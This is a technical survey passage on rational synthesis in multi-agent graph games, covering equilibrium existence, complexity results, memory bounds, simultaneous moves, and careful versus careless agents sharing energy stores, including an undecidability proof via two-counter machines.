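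Non-cooperative synthesis works better when the other agents need something from the system. Condurache and colleagues (2016) give an example with three states, which we can call *door*, *lock* and *exit*. At *door*, agent 1 can wait or enter *lock*. At *lock*, agent 0 can hold agent 1 there or let it out through *exit*. Agent 0's objective is to get agent 1 into *lock*, and agent 1's is to reach *exit*. If agent 0's strategy is to hold agent 1 forever, agent 1 loses either way and may as well wait at *door*. If agent 0's strategy is to let agent 1 out, agent 1 wins by entering, so it enters in every equilibrium and agent 0 achieves its objective.

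This game also shows why the algorithm for cooperative synthesis does not work here. Agent 0 cannot win a zero-sum game in which it must ensure that *if* the play is an equilibrium outcome, *then* it satisfies $\varphi_0$. Agent 1 can wait at *door* for ever, and since it loses without entering its winning region, the play counts as an equilibrium outcome. But it is an outcome only of equilibria in which agent 0 holds agent 1 in the lock. Once agent 0 commits to opening the exit, waiting is no longer an equilibrium. The condition on plays does not depend on which strategy of agent 0 made them stable. Condurache and colleagues therefore represent each strategy of agent 0 as an infinite tree, which branches wherever the other agents have a choice, and construct an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that solve the problem.

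### How much computation the two problems need

Their paper gives the complexity of both problems for turn-based games. In the table, "few agents" means the number of agents is fixed in advance, and EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in singly exponential time, $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial $p$.

| Objectives | Cooperative, many agents | Cooperative, few agents | Non-cooperative, many agents | Non-cooperative, few agents |
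|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | PTIME | PTIME | PSPACE-complete | PTIME |
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | NP-complete | PTIME | PSPACE-complete | PTIME |
| Parity | NP-complete | PTIME | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | in PSPACE, NP-hard |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A co-Büchi objective requires the play to visit a given set of states only finitely often.

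The entry for cooperative synthesis with parity objectives and few agents is the only one newer than 2016. Computing the winning regions was the only obstacle to a polynomial-time algorithm, and the algorithm that Kalai reported in November 2026 removes it. Ummels had already shown that the rest takes polynomial time once the set of losers is known. The restriction to few agents matters because the number of possible sets of losers grows exponentially, from at most eight with three agents to about a billion with thirty.

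With Büchi objectives, the program doesn't have to guess, even when there are many agents. Visiting more states can only help an agent meet a Büchi objective, so the program can consider a whole strongly connected part at once. The losers are the agents with no target state in that part. The program deletes their winning regions, splits what remains into strongly connected parts and repeats. An agent that loses in one part also loses in any smaller part of it, so the program never has to restore a deleted state. If certain agents are required to lose, the program deletes their target states at the start.

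With co-Büchi objectives, the choice of losers can encode a Boolean satisfiability problem. In Ummels's proof of NP-hardness, agent 0 cycles forever through a list of clauses and picks one literal to satisfy each, either a variable $X_i$ or its negation. Picking $X_i$ takes the play to a positive state of agent $i$, and picking the negation takes it to a negative state. Agent $i$ wins if the play visits its positive states only finitely often. From a negative state, it can also move to a dead end, which makes agent 0 lose. If agent 0 keeps using $X_i$, agent $i$ loses, so a single visit to one of its negative states would let it move to the dead end and win. Agent 0 can therefore win in an equilibrium only if its choices eventually form a consistent assignment that satisfies every clause. The losers are then the agents whose variables agent 0 keeps using as true.

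For LTL, rational synthesis is at least as hard as controller synthesis, which is a special case of it. If the environment is a single agent with the objective $\neg\varphi_0$, then in any equilibrium that satisfies $\varphi_0$, that agent loses and can't win by changing its strategy, so $\sigma_0$ guarantees $\varphi_0$ against everything the agent could do. Fisman and colleagues proved that doubly exponential time is also enough for the cooperative problem, and Kupferman and colleagues proved the same for the non-cooperative one. Taking the agents' interests into account therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder worst-case complexity class. Kupferman and Shenwald later gave separate tight bounds in terms of the game graph, the system's objectives and the environment's objectives in *The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis*.

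Simpler formulas bring the cost down. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, study objectives in a fragment of LTL called GR(1):

$$(\Box\Diamond\psi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\Box\Diamond\psi_m)\rightarrow(\Box\Diamond\theta_1\wedge\dots\wedge\Box\Diamond\theta_r),$$

where the $\psi$s and $\theta$s describe single moments. The patrol robot's "if alarms keep coming, so do resets" has this form. If the agents' goals and the system objective are all in GR(1), a program can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable equilibrium exists, for any fixed number of agents. If only the agents' goals are in GR(1) and the system objective is in full LTL, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

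Richer models, by contrast, make the decision problems harder. An agent might rank several outcomes instead of only winning or losing. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) allows any preference relation over a finite set of payoffs, and deciding whether an equilibrium meets given minimum payoffs is then EXPTIME-complete. For turn-based games with random moves, *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) proves that it is even undecidable whether some equilibrium makes a given agent win with probability 1.

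### How much the agents must remember

The courier has to remember whether the sweeper has ever gone to *bay*. No strategy without memory, even a randomised one, can replace this strategy. If the courier leaves *hall* with a fixed positive probability, the sweeper can sweep after every delivery and win with probability 1. If the courier never leaves *hall*, there are no deliveries.

Ummels proved that if a parity game with $k$ agents and $n$ states has an equilibrium with the required winners and losers, it has one that needs only modest memory and can be carried out by a machine with $O(kn)$ states. The machine needs about $k$ states to go round the loop, since it only has to visit one decisive priority for each agent in turn. For each of these, it also records the current position in the arena so that it can detect when an agent leaves the path. After a deviation, it only has to store which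 agent to punish.

Agents sometimes need no memory if any equilibrium is acceptable. Alluwaym and colleagues proved in 2026 that a memoryless equilibrium always exists when every agent has a reachability objective, a safety objective or a parity objective with priorities 0, 1 and 2, in any mixture. The strategies, which may be randomised, form an equilibrium from every state of the arena and can be computed in polynomial time.

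A coin toss at each visit replaces memory and ensures that the play keeps reaching every state in some part of the arena. In their example of why randomisation can be necessary, six players in a circle pass a token to either neighbour. Every second player wants the token to leave its neighbourhood, which is its own place and the two beside it. The other three want it to stay in theirs. If the first three all pass counterclockwise, the other three do best to pass it back clockwise, but then each of the first three would do better to pass clockwise too. The remaining combinations of fixed directions are also unstable.

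The result fails with priorities 1, 2 and 3, and some games have no memoryless equilibrium even with randomisation. The theorem also does not extend to an equilibrium that must meet a system objective. The courier and the sweeper do have a memoryless equilibrium, in which the courier always goes to *gate*, the sweeper always goes on to *bay*, both win, and the dust never settles.

### Agents that move at the same time

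Robots often act simultaneously, in which case a deterministic equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two agents each choose $a$ or $b$ at the same moment, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they choose, the loser would have won by switching. *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (Almagor, Alur and Bansal, 2018) gives a similar game with costs, in which one of the two agents can always reduce its cost by changing its action.

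Neither agent in the matching game can force a win, so both winning regions are empty, yet every play is unstable. The turn-based argument fails here because the game is not determined, so an agent's inability to force a win doesn't mean that the others can force it to lose. Almagor and colleagues point out that the others must choose their punishment before they know how the agent will deviate.

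Gutierrez and colleagues gave a corrected condition for GR(1) objectives in 2022. They call a state punishing for agent $j$ if the others have a joint strategy from there that makes $j$ lose whatever $j$ does. Let $\mathsf{Pun}_j$ be the set of these states. At each step the condition looks at the state $s$ together with the actions $\vec a$ that all the agents choose there. For every loser $j$ and every action $a'_j$ that $j$ could have chosen instead, the next state must be punishing:

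$$\mathsf{tr}\big(s,(\vec a_{-j},a'_j)\big)\in \mathsf{Pun}_j ,$$

where $\mathsf{tr}$ gives the next state. An equilibrium exists exactly when some path that ends in a repeating cycle passes this test at every step. The construction assumes that the agents can see one another's actions. If they see only the resulting state, several agents may be under suspicion, and the punishment has to work against each of them. If agents have only partial information about the play, the problem becomes undecidable with more than two players, as Gutierrez and colleagues noted in 2020.

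Missing equilibria also create a loophole in non-cooperative synthesis. If agent 0 can choose a strategy that leaves the others with no equilibrium, then "every equilibrium satisfies $\varphi_0$" is vacuously true. Brice calls a similar problem, with other kinds of equilibrium that may not exist, "the temptation of chaos". He proposes requiring the specification to hold against every response that is as rational as possible.

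Simultaneous moves change the complexity less than one might expect. The LTL results of Fisman, Kupferman and their colleagues already assume them. For reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) shows that the non-cooperative problem is in PSPACE, as in turn-based games, and can be solved in polynomial time when the number of agents is fixed. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) extends the analysis to equilibria that must also reach a given level of social welfare or be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for some agent and worse for none.

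## Careless and careful agents with one shared resource

With unlimited energy, A's parcel is not delivered in any equilibrium. The shared battery can change that, since B's delivery uses more energy than A's. But the battery restrains B only if B prefers not to drain it, so the model needs an assumption about each agent's preferences about draining the battery. Condurache and colleagues proposed two such assumptions in their 2019 workshop paper, and in 2021 they showed how to compute equilibria under each.

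### Two attitudes to a common store

Let $\mathsf{Obj}_i$ be the set of plays that meet agent $i$'s temporal objective, and let $\mathsf{Feas}$ be the set of feasible plays, on which the level never falls below zero. The 2019 paper gives each agent a specification $\mathsf{Spec}_i$, the set of plays for which its payoff is 1:

$$\text{careless: } \mathsf{Spec}_i = \mathsf{Obj}_i, \qquad\qquad \text{careful: } \mathsf{Spec}_i = \mathsf{Obj}_i \cap \mathsf{Feas}.$$

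Agent 0 is always careful. The cooperative problem is to find a 0-fixed equilibrium whose play lies in $\mathsf{Obj}_0\cap\mathsf{Feas}$.

The recommended play has to be feasible in either case, so the two kinds of agent differ only in the deviations that tempt them. A careless loser deviates if it can reach its goal at all. A careful loser deviates only if it can reach its goal without exhausting the store at any point. Condurache and colleagues wrote this condition out in 2021. For every agent $i$ other than agent 0 and every strategy $\tau$ that $i$ could use instead,

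$$\mathsf{play}(\sigma_{-i},\tau)\in \mathsf{Obj}_i\cap\mathsf{Feas} \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathsf{play}(\sigma)\in\mathsf{Obj}_i .$$

Without "$\cap\,\mathsf{Feas}$", this is the condition for careless agents. A careful agent has fewer profitable deviations, so every solution for careless agents is also a solution for careful ones.

The paper presents the shared store as a common-pool resource, the kind of commons that Elinor Ostrom studied. Her cases contradicted the widespread belief that self-interested users were bound to ruin any such resource, and she identified design principles that the successful communities shared.

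The model captures only part of this. Ostrom's principles include monitoring by the users and sanctions that start small and grow with repeated offences. In the model, monitoring is perfect and effortless because every agent sees the whole history, and punishment, once begun, lasts forever. Like her work, the model concerns whether users can have rules that none of them gains by breaking.

### Careless agents

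A careless agent's winning region doesn't depend on the battery. Robot B can force its own delivery from state *b* even when the battery is empty, because its objective allows the level to fall to −2. So, as before, an equilibrium play must never visit the winning region of an agent that loses. The only new requirement is that the play itself be feasible.

The program starts as before, by guessing the losers and deleting their winning regions. Condurache and colleagues showed in 2021 that it then only has to consider plays of the form

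$$h_1\,(h_{\mathrm{acc}})^{k}\,h_2\,\bigl(h_{\mathrm{par}}\;\ell_1\,(h_{\mathrm{ch}})^{m}\,\ell_2\bigr)^{\omega},$$

where the superscript $\omega$ means "repeat forever". The cycle $h_{\mathrm{par}}$ visits the states that decide who wins. The accumulating cycle $h_{\mathrm{acc}}$ comes near the start, and the agents go round it $k$ times to build up a reserve. If $h_{\mathrm{par}}$ uses more energy than it gains, they also go round the charging cycle $h_{\mathrm{ch}}$ $m$ times in every round to make up the loss. The other pieces are connecting paths.

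Suppose the courier and the sweeper share a battery that starts empty and gains 1 unit for each turn the courier waits in *hall*. The trip to *gate* uses 3 units and the way back uses 2, whether the sweeper returns directly or through *bay*, so each loop between *hall* and *gate* loses 5 units. Waiting in *hall* can serve as both the accumulating and the charging cycle. The courier waits five turns before each trip, and the level runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 0 and repeats. The charging cycle recurs forever, so its states also count towards everyone's objectives. This does no harm here because nobody delivers or sweeps in *hall*.

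When costs are written in binary, $k$ and $m$ can be exponentially large. The program doesn't have to write them down, because it only needs to check that the cycle gains energy. A solution therefore has a short proof, and the problem stays in NP for parity objectives, as it was without a battery. For Büchi objectives, the 2021 paper sketches a polynomial-time procedure that applies Chatterjee and Doyen's single-player algorithm to each strongly connected part of the arena and deletes states from which a loser could win.

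For the two robots, the search fails immediately because every path to *done-A* passes through state *b*, which is in B's winning region. If B is careless, no number of charges gives a solution.

### Careful agents and the credit threshold

Whether a careful agent can win from a state also depends on how much energy is left. For each state $s$ and agent $i$, let $\mathsf{Credit}(s,i)$ be the smallest energy level at which $i$, starting from $s$, can force its objective and keep the store from falling below zero, even if all the other agents combine against it. If no finite level is enough, the threshold is $\infty$. For the inspection robot that works alone, the threshold is 0 at the charger, 10 in the corridor and 20 at the work site. Chatterjee and Doyen's algorithm for energy parity games computes these thresholds when it is run on the initial credit problem for each agent in turn, with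 all the others as its opponent.

Write $x$ for the current level, $\varphi_i$ for agent $i$'s objective, and $s$ for the statement that the play is in state $s$. For parity objectives, a solution with careful agents exists exactly when some play satisfies

$$\varphi_0\;\wedge\;\Box(x\ge 0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i\ge 1}\Bigl(\neg\varphi_i\rightarrow\Box\,\neg\!\!\bigvee_{s:\ \mathsf{Credit}(s,i)<\infty}\!\!\bigl(s\wedge x\ge\mathsf{Credit}(s,i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

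- $\varphi_0$ is the system objective.
- $\Box(x\ge 0)$ requires the play to be feasible.
- The large conjunction contains one condition for each agent other than agent 0. Because of "$\neg\varphi_i\rightarrow$", the condition restricts the play only if agent $i$ loses.
- The rest of the condition requires that the play never be in a state $s$ with the level at or above $i$'s threshold for $s$.

The argument is the same as for games without a battery, except that a loser now also needs enough energy to switch to its winning strategy. If the battery level is always below the threshold, then whenever the loser deviates from the play, the other agents have a joint strategy that either keeps the loser from its goal or drains the battery.

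In the last case, the equilibrium may depend on the other agents' threat to run the battery flat, even though they are careful too. Like the courier's threat to stay in *hall*, this threat may not be credible.

When agents are careless, a play must avoid certain states altogether, but when they are careful, it may pass through a state from which a loser could win with a fuller battery, as long as the battery level is then too low for that loser to win. The battery level therefore has an upper limit in some states, as well as a lower limit of zero in every state.

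### The two robots with a careful B

Let A be agent 0. From *b*, B needs 2 units to make its own delivery, so $\mathsf{Credit}(b,B)=2$. From *a*, no amount is enough, because A can keep charging forever and never hand over, so $\mathsf{Credit}(a,B)=\infty$. B's credit is also infinite at *done-A*, where the run is over.

If A's parcel arrives, B loses, so the level at *b* must be below 2. It must also be at least 1, or A's delivery would exhaust the battery. B receives $k-1$ units, which leaves

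$$1\le k-1<2,$$

and the only solution is $k=2$.

| Charges $k$ | B receives | Level after A's delivery | Level after B's delivery | Joint planning | Careless B | Careful B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | fails | fails | fails |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | fails | fails | fails |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | works | fails | works |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | works | fails | fails |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | works | fails | fails |

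At $k=3$, there is enough charge for B to make its own delivery, and B has an incentive to do so. The equilibrium therefore no longer exists, and adding more charges doesn't restore it. A joint planner would treat the third charge as a harmless safety margin.

The same thing happens if someone else fills the battery. If it starts with $c$ units, B receives $c+k-1$, which must equal 1. With $c=3$, B would receive 2 units even if A handed over at once. A has no way to waste energy, so the game has no solution. An engineer who designs for careful agents therefore can't assume that extra capacity or a fuller initial charge is a conservative choice.

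### An agent with nothing left to lose

The solution at $k=2$ is weak because B gets 0 whichever delivery it makes, so it has no reason to accept or reject the recommended one. If B makes A's delivery, it misses its own goal. If B makes its own delivery, the level falls to −1, which puts the play outside $\mathsf{Spec}_B$.

The papers' informal descriptions suggest a stronger restriction than the formal definition does. In the three-agent example from 2021, the third agent has 1 unit left and needs 2 to reach its own goal. Condurache and colleagues conclude that in the careful setting the agent "cannot go to this state". Under their formal definition, the agent can still make that move, and doing so doesn't lower its payoff. In 2022 Condurache and colleagues wrote that their players would be dissatisfied if a resource fell below zero, but an agent that loses anyway already has the lowest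 possible payoff.

This makes no difference to cooperative synthesis, which only asks whether a suitable equilibrium exists. Non-cooperative synthesis fails, because every equilibrium has to qualify:

- With $k=0$ or $k=1$, both deliveries exhaust the battery.
- With $k=2$, the profile in which B makes its own delivery is also a 0-fixed equilibrium, and it exhausts the battery.
- With $k\ge 3$, B makes its own delivery in every equilibrium.
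- If A charges forever, nobody delivers anything.

*Synthesis of Resource-Aware Controllers Against Rational Agents* (Condurache, Dima and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar failure with a careless agent. Both agents want to reach the same final state. The second agent moves last, and before going there it can circle on the spot any number of times, using 1 unit of the store each time. It reaches its goal either way, so it has no reason to avoid exhausting the store. A careful agent in its place would go straight to the goal, because circling even once when the store is empty would turn its success into a failure. Carefulness thus gives an agent a reason to protect the store only if it can still win.

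### Ranking exhaustion last

One way to close the gap is to use three payoffs instead of two:

$$u_i=\begin{cases}2 & \text{if the play is feasible and meets agent } i\text{'s objective,}\\ 1 & \text{if it is feasible but does not,}\\ 0 & \text{if it exhausts the store.}\end{cases}$$

At $k=2$, B now gets 1 for making A's delivery and 0 for making its own. B makes A's delivery in every equilibrium, so charging twice and handing over also solves the non-cooperative problem.

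The change does not affect the cooperative problem. A cooperative solution must be feasible, so every agent gets at least 1. An agent can improve only from 1 to 2, which requires a feasible play that meets its objective. This is the same profitable deviation as in the definition of careful agents, so the credit formula remains correct.

An agent that loses can still be indifferent between two feasible plays. If B could also drop A's parcel without using any energy, it would get 1 for that too, and A's strategy would no longer guarantee a delivery.

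The new ranking also makes some unpleasant threats effective. In the example of the courier and the sweeper, with the courier as agent 0, the non-cooperative problem had no solution without a battery, because the sweeper had nothing to lose by going to *bay*. With a battery, the courier can threaten to set out for *gate* on an empty battery if the sweeper ever goes to *bay*. The sweeper would then lose its payoff of 1 by going there, so it returns directly to *hall* in every equilibrium, and deliveries continue with no sweeping. This controller satisfies the specification, but it will ruin the battery if the sweeper ever goes to *bay* by mistake.

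Another approach is to require a strong secure equilibrium, in which no coalition can harm another player without also harming one of its own members. Brice proposes these equilibria as a model of safe protocols among agents that don't trust one another. With the original payoffs, the recommended profile at $k=2$ fails this test, because B can make A lose without making itself worse off. The profile passes once B ranks exhaustion last. The test therefore identifies the problem, but making the profile safe still requires changing B's preferences. Deciding whether a parity game has a strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs is PSPACE-complete.

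Agents can also rank plays more finely. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent's preferences with a finite automaton that reads two plays side by side and determines whether the agent prefers the second. This covers lexicographic orders, which compare plays by one criterion and use another to break ties. For preferences of this kind, cooperative synthesis is PSPACE-complete but non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable. The undecidability result concerns arbitrary preferences, so it doesn't settle the case of three fixed payoffs. A finite automaton can't track a battery level that may rise without limit, so the method suits only batteries with a maximum capacity.

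Some tie-breakers don't protect the common pool. *Existence and Verification of Nash Equilibria in Non-Cooperative Contribution Games* (Troquard, 2024) studies players who choose how much of their own supplies to put into one. If two outcomes are equally good for a player, it prefers the one where it contributes less. In the paper's example, you bring four glasses of wine to a cooking party and want to drink two. Bruno has rice and Carmen has onions, and each wants a risotto made with one portion of rice, one onion and one glass of wine. If nobody minds competing for the food, in one equilibrium Bruno and Carmen supply the ingredients for a single risotto, and both count it as a success.

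Troquard therefore introduces contention-averse players, who reject an outcome if the pool can't satisfy everyone it seems to satisfy. That equilibrium disappears, and one with two risottos takes its place. Then Edward arrives with nothing and wants three glasses. You and Edward want five glasses in total, but there are only four. Sharing the wine would now cause contention, so you keep the bottle in your bag. In the only remaining equilibrium, nobody contributes anything. As with the third charge, concern for the shared pool doesn't always help the people who depend on it.

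### Making careless agents behave

An engineer can sometimes get good behaviour from careless agents by controlling the right state. Condurache and colleagues give an example in their 2023 paper. The store starts empty, and agent 1 can charge it by 1 unit as often as it likes before passing the turn to agent 0. Agent 0 can then move to a final state that both agents want to reach, and the move uses 1 unit. If the engineer has agent 0 make this move only when the store holds at least 1 unit, and otherwise stay where it is, agent 1 has to charge the store at least once to reach its own goal, even though it cares nothing about the store. It does so in every equilibrium, so the non-cooperative problem has a solution.

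This doesn't work for the two robots, because B makes the last move. A can decide how much energy B receives, but A can't reward B afterward for using it well.

In general, the 2023 paper reduces the problem to a zero-sum game between two players called Constructor and Spoiler. Constructor chooses agent 0's moves, and Spoiler proposes moves for the others. If the play stays feasible, Constructor has done its job. If the play exhausts the store, Constructor can still win by showing that the play was not an equilibrium outcome, because some losing agent had a profitable deviation. A second condition prevents it from claiming deviations that wouldn't really have paid off. After translation into parity objectives, Constructor's winning condition is

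$$(\mathsf{Feas}\cup\mathsf{Parity}_1)\cap\mathsf{Parity}_2 .$$

From some states, Constructor can force both parity conditions at once, and the battery level no longer matters. The program replaces the moves from these states with loops that leave the battery level unchanged and count as a win. Everywhere else, Constructor must keep the level at zero or above until it reaches such a state, so the result is an ordinary energy parity game.

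For careless agents with LTL objectives, the whole problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, whether the engineer wants only to protect the store or also has a temporal objective. In 2019 Condurache and colleagues described the non-cooperative problem for careful agents as ongoing work, and the 2023 paper leaves it out.

### How much computation the battery adds

The table gives the complexity of cooperative synthesis with many agents. The last column is for costs written in unary, where a cost of 100 takes a hundred symbols instead of seven binary digits.

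| Objectives | No resource | Careless agents, binary or unary | Careful agents, binary | Careful agents, unary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | in NP |
| Parity | NP-complete | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

The 2021 paper proves only that the unary problem for careful agents is in NP. For parity objectives, the problem is also NP-hard, because a game without a resource is the special case in which every cost is zero.

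Careful agents allow more solutions than careless ones, but those solutions are harder to find. With careless agents, extra energy does no harm, so a program can treat any cycle that gains energy as an unlimited supply. With careful agents, one extra round of the cycle can lift the level above a loser's threshold, so the exact number of rounds matters. Polynomial memory is still enough, even though a play may be exponentially long, because the program can follow the play step by step and store only the current state, the energy level and a little bookkeeping. Condurache and colleagues prove PSPACE-hardness by making such a game imitate a bounded counter, with only two agents and simple reachability goals.

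In the unary case, the program replaces each edge with a chain of edges that change the level by at most 1. If a solution exists, one exists whose play in this larger arena has a description of polynomial length, so the program can guess and check it. The unit of measurement determines which column applies in practice. If the model tracks a battery in percentage points, no useful move uses more than 100, so the unary result is the relevant one. If the model tracks the same battery in millijoules, the unary description may be too long to write down.

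The papers give three different bounds for LTL objectives. In 2019, Condurache and colleagues stated that cooperative synthesis with careless agents is 2EXPTIME-complete. In 2021, they gave only a triply exponential time upper bound for both kinds of agent and the doubly exponential lower bound from controller synthesis, and said they were working on the gap. In 2022, they gave a doubly exponential space bound for careful agents, both in their longer paper and in its short version (Condurache, Dima and colleagues, 2022, *Careful rational synthesis in games with multiple common resources*).

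The bounds are compatible. All of them can be derived from the parity game of doubly exponential size that LTL formulas produce. For careful agents, an algorithm that needs space polynomial in the size of this game uses doubly exponential memory. Such an algorithm can run for at most triply exponential time before it repeats a configuration, so the 2022 bound implies the 2021 bound and is sharper.

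The 2019 bound is the right one for careless agents. The program can try every possible set of losers, which multiplies the work by at most a single exponential. For each set, it solves some parity games and searches one graph. All of this takes at most doubly exponential time, so sharing a battery among careless agents does not raise the worst-case complexity class for LTL. For careful agents with an unlimited store, the known bounds leave a gap between doubly exponential time and doubly exponential space.

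All these problems are at least decidable, but only because the agents share a single energy level. If each agent has its own level to protect, no algorithm can decide whether a given controller succeeds in every equilibrium, as Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023) proved in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*.

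## Several resources and limited storage

Besides electricity, warehouse robots may share a stock of packing material or a tank of cleaning water, and a single number can't represent all of these. In 2022 Condurache and colleagues therefore put a list of integers on every edge of the arena, one for each shared store. A feasible play must now keep every store at zero or above, and this is the only change to the definition of a careful agent.

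An algorithm can always decide whether careful agents have a suitable equilibrium if they share one store, but no algorithm can always do so for two stores, even when there are only two agents and each just wants to reach a certain state. The problem becomes decidable if every store has a maximum capacity.

### A game that imitates a computer

The proof uses two-counter machines. Such a machine has a finite list of instructions and two counters that can hold whole numbers of any size. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero. If the tested counter is zero, the machine jumps to one instruction, and otherwise it subtracts 1 from that counter and jumps to another. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts. We can assume that the machine empties both counters before halting.

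Condurache and colleagues translate each machine into a game that has a solution exactly when the machine halts. The levels of the two stores represent the machine's two counters. Agent 1 runs the program by choosing the next step at each instruction. Its objective, which is also the system objective, is to reach a state *win*. Agent 2's objective is to reach *out₁* or *out₂*. All three are final states, so the play never leaves them.

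Agent 1 could cheat, for instance by treating a full counter as an empty one. To prevent this, the game routes every step through a small group of states, called a gadget. Suppose a step changes counter $i$ by $w_i$ and is legal only if the counter holds at least $m_i$ and at most $d_i$ before the change. The gadget for this step is as follows.

| From | Who moves | To | Change in store 1 | Change in store 2 |
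|---|---|---|---|---|
| current instruction | agent 1 | *check* | 0 | 0 |
| *check* | agent 2 | *out₁* | $-(d_1+1)$ | 0 |
| *check* | agent 2 | *out₂* | 0 | $-(d_2+1)$ |
| *check* | agent 2 | *refund* | $-m_1$ | $-m_2$ |
| *refund* | agent 2 | next instruction | $m_1+w_1$ | $m_2+w_2$ |

The exits enforce the upper limits. If store 1 holds $c$ units, leaving through *out₁* brings it to $c-(d_1+1)$, which is zero or more exactly when $c>d_1$. The store therefore holds enough units for agent 2 to take the exit exactly when the counter is above its limit. Agent 2 loses on any play that ends at *win*, so if the store held enough units for an exit along the way, taking it would be a profitable deviation. If a step has no upper limit for a counter, the gadget leaves out that counter's exit.

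Subtracting units and then refunding them enforces the lower limits. Moving to *refund* takes $m_1$ units from store 1 and $m_2$ from store 2. If either store holds too little, it falls below zero and the play is no longer feasible. Otherwise, the next move returns the units and adds the change that the program specifies.

For example, the instruction "if counter 1 is zero, go to *p*; otherwise subtract 1 and go to *q*" has two branches. The branch to *p* has an upper limit of 0, so its exit uses 1 unit. The branch to *q* has a lower limit of 1 and a change of −1, so the gadget takes 1 unit and returns none. If the counter holds 3 and agent 1 chooses *p*, agent 2 can use 1 unit to exit and win. If the counter holds 0 and agent 1 chooses *q*, the level falls to −1. Agent 1 can avoid both outcomes only by choosing the branch the machine would take.

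A final gadget connects the halting instruction to *win*. Agent 2 can move to *win* without using any resources, leave through *out₁* by using 1 unit from store 1, or leave through *out₂* by using 1 unit from store 2. It chooses *win* only if both stores are empty.

If the machine halts, agent 1 can copy its run while agent 2 always passes. The play is feasible and reaches *win*, and agent 2 never has enough resources to take an exit, so the profile is a solution. Conversely, suppose the game has a solution. Agent 1 stayed within every lower limit because the play is feasible, and within every upper limit because agent 2 had no profitable deviation. The play is therefore a valid run of the machine that halts with empty counters. An algorithm for the synthesis problem would thus decide whether machines halt, which is impossible.

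### What makes the problem undecidable

Having several stores does not by itself make controller synthesis undecidable. In *Perfect Half Space Games*, Colcombet, Jurdziński and colleagues (2017) studied controller synthesis with any number of unlimited stores and a parity objective. Deciding whether the controller can win from given initial levels is 2EXPTIME-complete. Extra energy never hurts a controller whose opponent is already hostile, so these games provide no way to test whether a store is empty.

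A careful loser supplies that test, because extra energy can give it a profitable deviation. The same happens in two-player games where the rules forbid any move that would take a counter below zero. According to *Solving Parity Games on Integer Vectors* (2013), such games with parity objectives are undecidable in general, but if only one player can change the counters, they are decidable and equivalent to energy games. If both players can change them, a player may have a move that is available only when a counter is high enough, much like agent 2's exits. *Infinite-state games with energy objectives beyond counters* (2026) finds that for some systems that combine counters with a stack, the energy version of the game, which lets counters go negative, is decidable, although a related game with non-negative counters is not.

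For parity objectives, cooperative synthesis with careless agents is decidable for any number of stores. As with one battery, a program can guess the losers and delete their winning regions. It then has to find a feasible play in what remains, which is a special case of the problem that Colcombet and colleagues solved, where the opponent never moves.

### Private energy levels

Undecidability also arises when each agent has its own store. In the energy games that Brice studies, an agent has no temporal goal and only has to keep its own energy from falling below zero. One of his examples is a hydrogen plant that must always have enough fuel in its tank for a delivery robot. He proves that no algorithm can decide whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which chosen agents win or lose.

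His proof also uses five agents to simulate a two-counter machine. Each counter has two agents, a mover and a checker, whose energy levels both equal the counter's value. The fifth agent, Witness, never moves, and it loses only if the machine halts. Each time the machine tests a counter, the mover declares whether that counter is zero.

- If the mover declares an empty counter positive, it has to pay 1, so its energy falls below zero and it loses. It would have done better to stay in a safe loop at the start of the game.
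- If the mover declares a positive counter zero, the checker can pay 1 to leave for a state where it is safe for ever. Otherwise the checker would lose when the machine halts, so leaving is profitable.

An equilibrium in which Witness loses therefore exists exactly when the machine halts.

Brice also shows that the failure is one-sided, because a search can confirm that a suitable equilibrium exists. By Dickson's lemma, any infinite sequence of equal-length lists of non-negative integers contains a list that is at least as large in every entry as an earlier one. Here, the lists are the winners' energy levels at each visit to a state that the play visits infinitely often, after every loser has run out. On some visit, therefore, no winner has less energy than on an earlier visit. The agents can repeat the part of the play between those two visits forever without harming any winner.

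Every equilibrium can thus be replaced by one with finite memory and the same winners. A program can list all finite-memory profiles and test each in turn, and Brice and colleagues showed that testing whether a profile is an equilibrium takes polynomial time. The program eventually finds a suitable equilibrium if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, so a long unsuccessful search doesn't show that there is none. No program can recognise all games that lack a suitable equilibrium.

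The same argument doesn't directly apply to careful agents with shared stores. Repeating a part of the play that gains energy doesn't harm the winners, but it may eventually give a loser enough energy to deviate.

### Giving every store a capacity

The simulated counters have to be able to grow without limit, which no real tank or battery can do. Condurache and colleagues therefore give store $i$ a capacity $B_i$. If the store holds $c_i$ and a move changes it by $\mathsf{cost}_i$, the new level is

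$$c_i' = \min(c_i+\mathsf{cost}_i,\; B_i).$$

Charging a full battery is allowed, but the surplus turns into heat, and water added to a full tank spills. It is still a failure if either level falls below zero.

Work on energy games distinguishes several kinds of upper limit. *Reachability Games with Relaxed Energy Constraints* (2019) uses "weak upper bound" for the rule above. Under a strict upper bound, a move that would overfill the store is a violation. A soft upper bound allows a limited number or amount of violations, which suits a pressure tank that can briefly withstand excess pressure.

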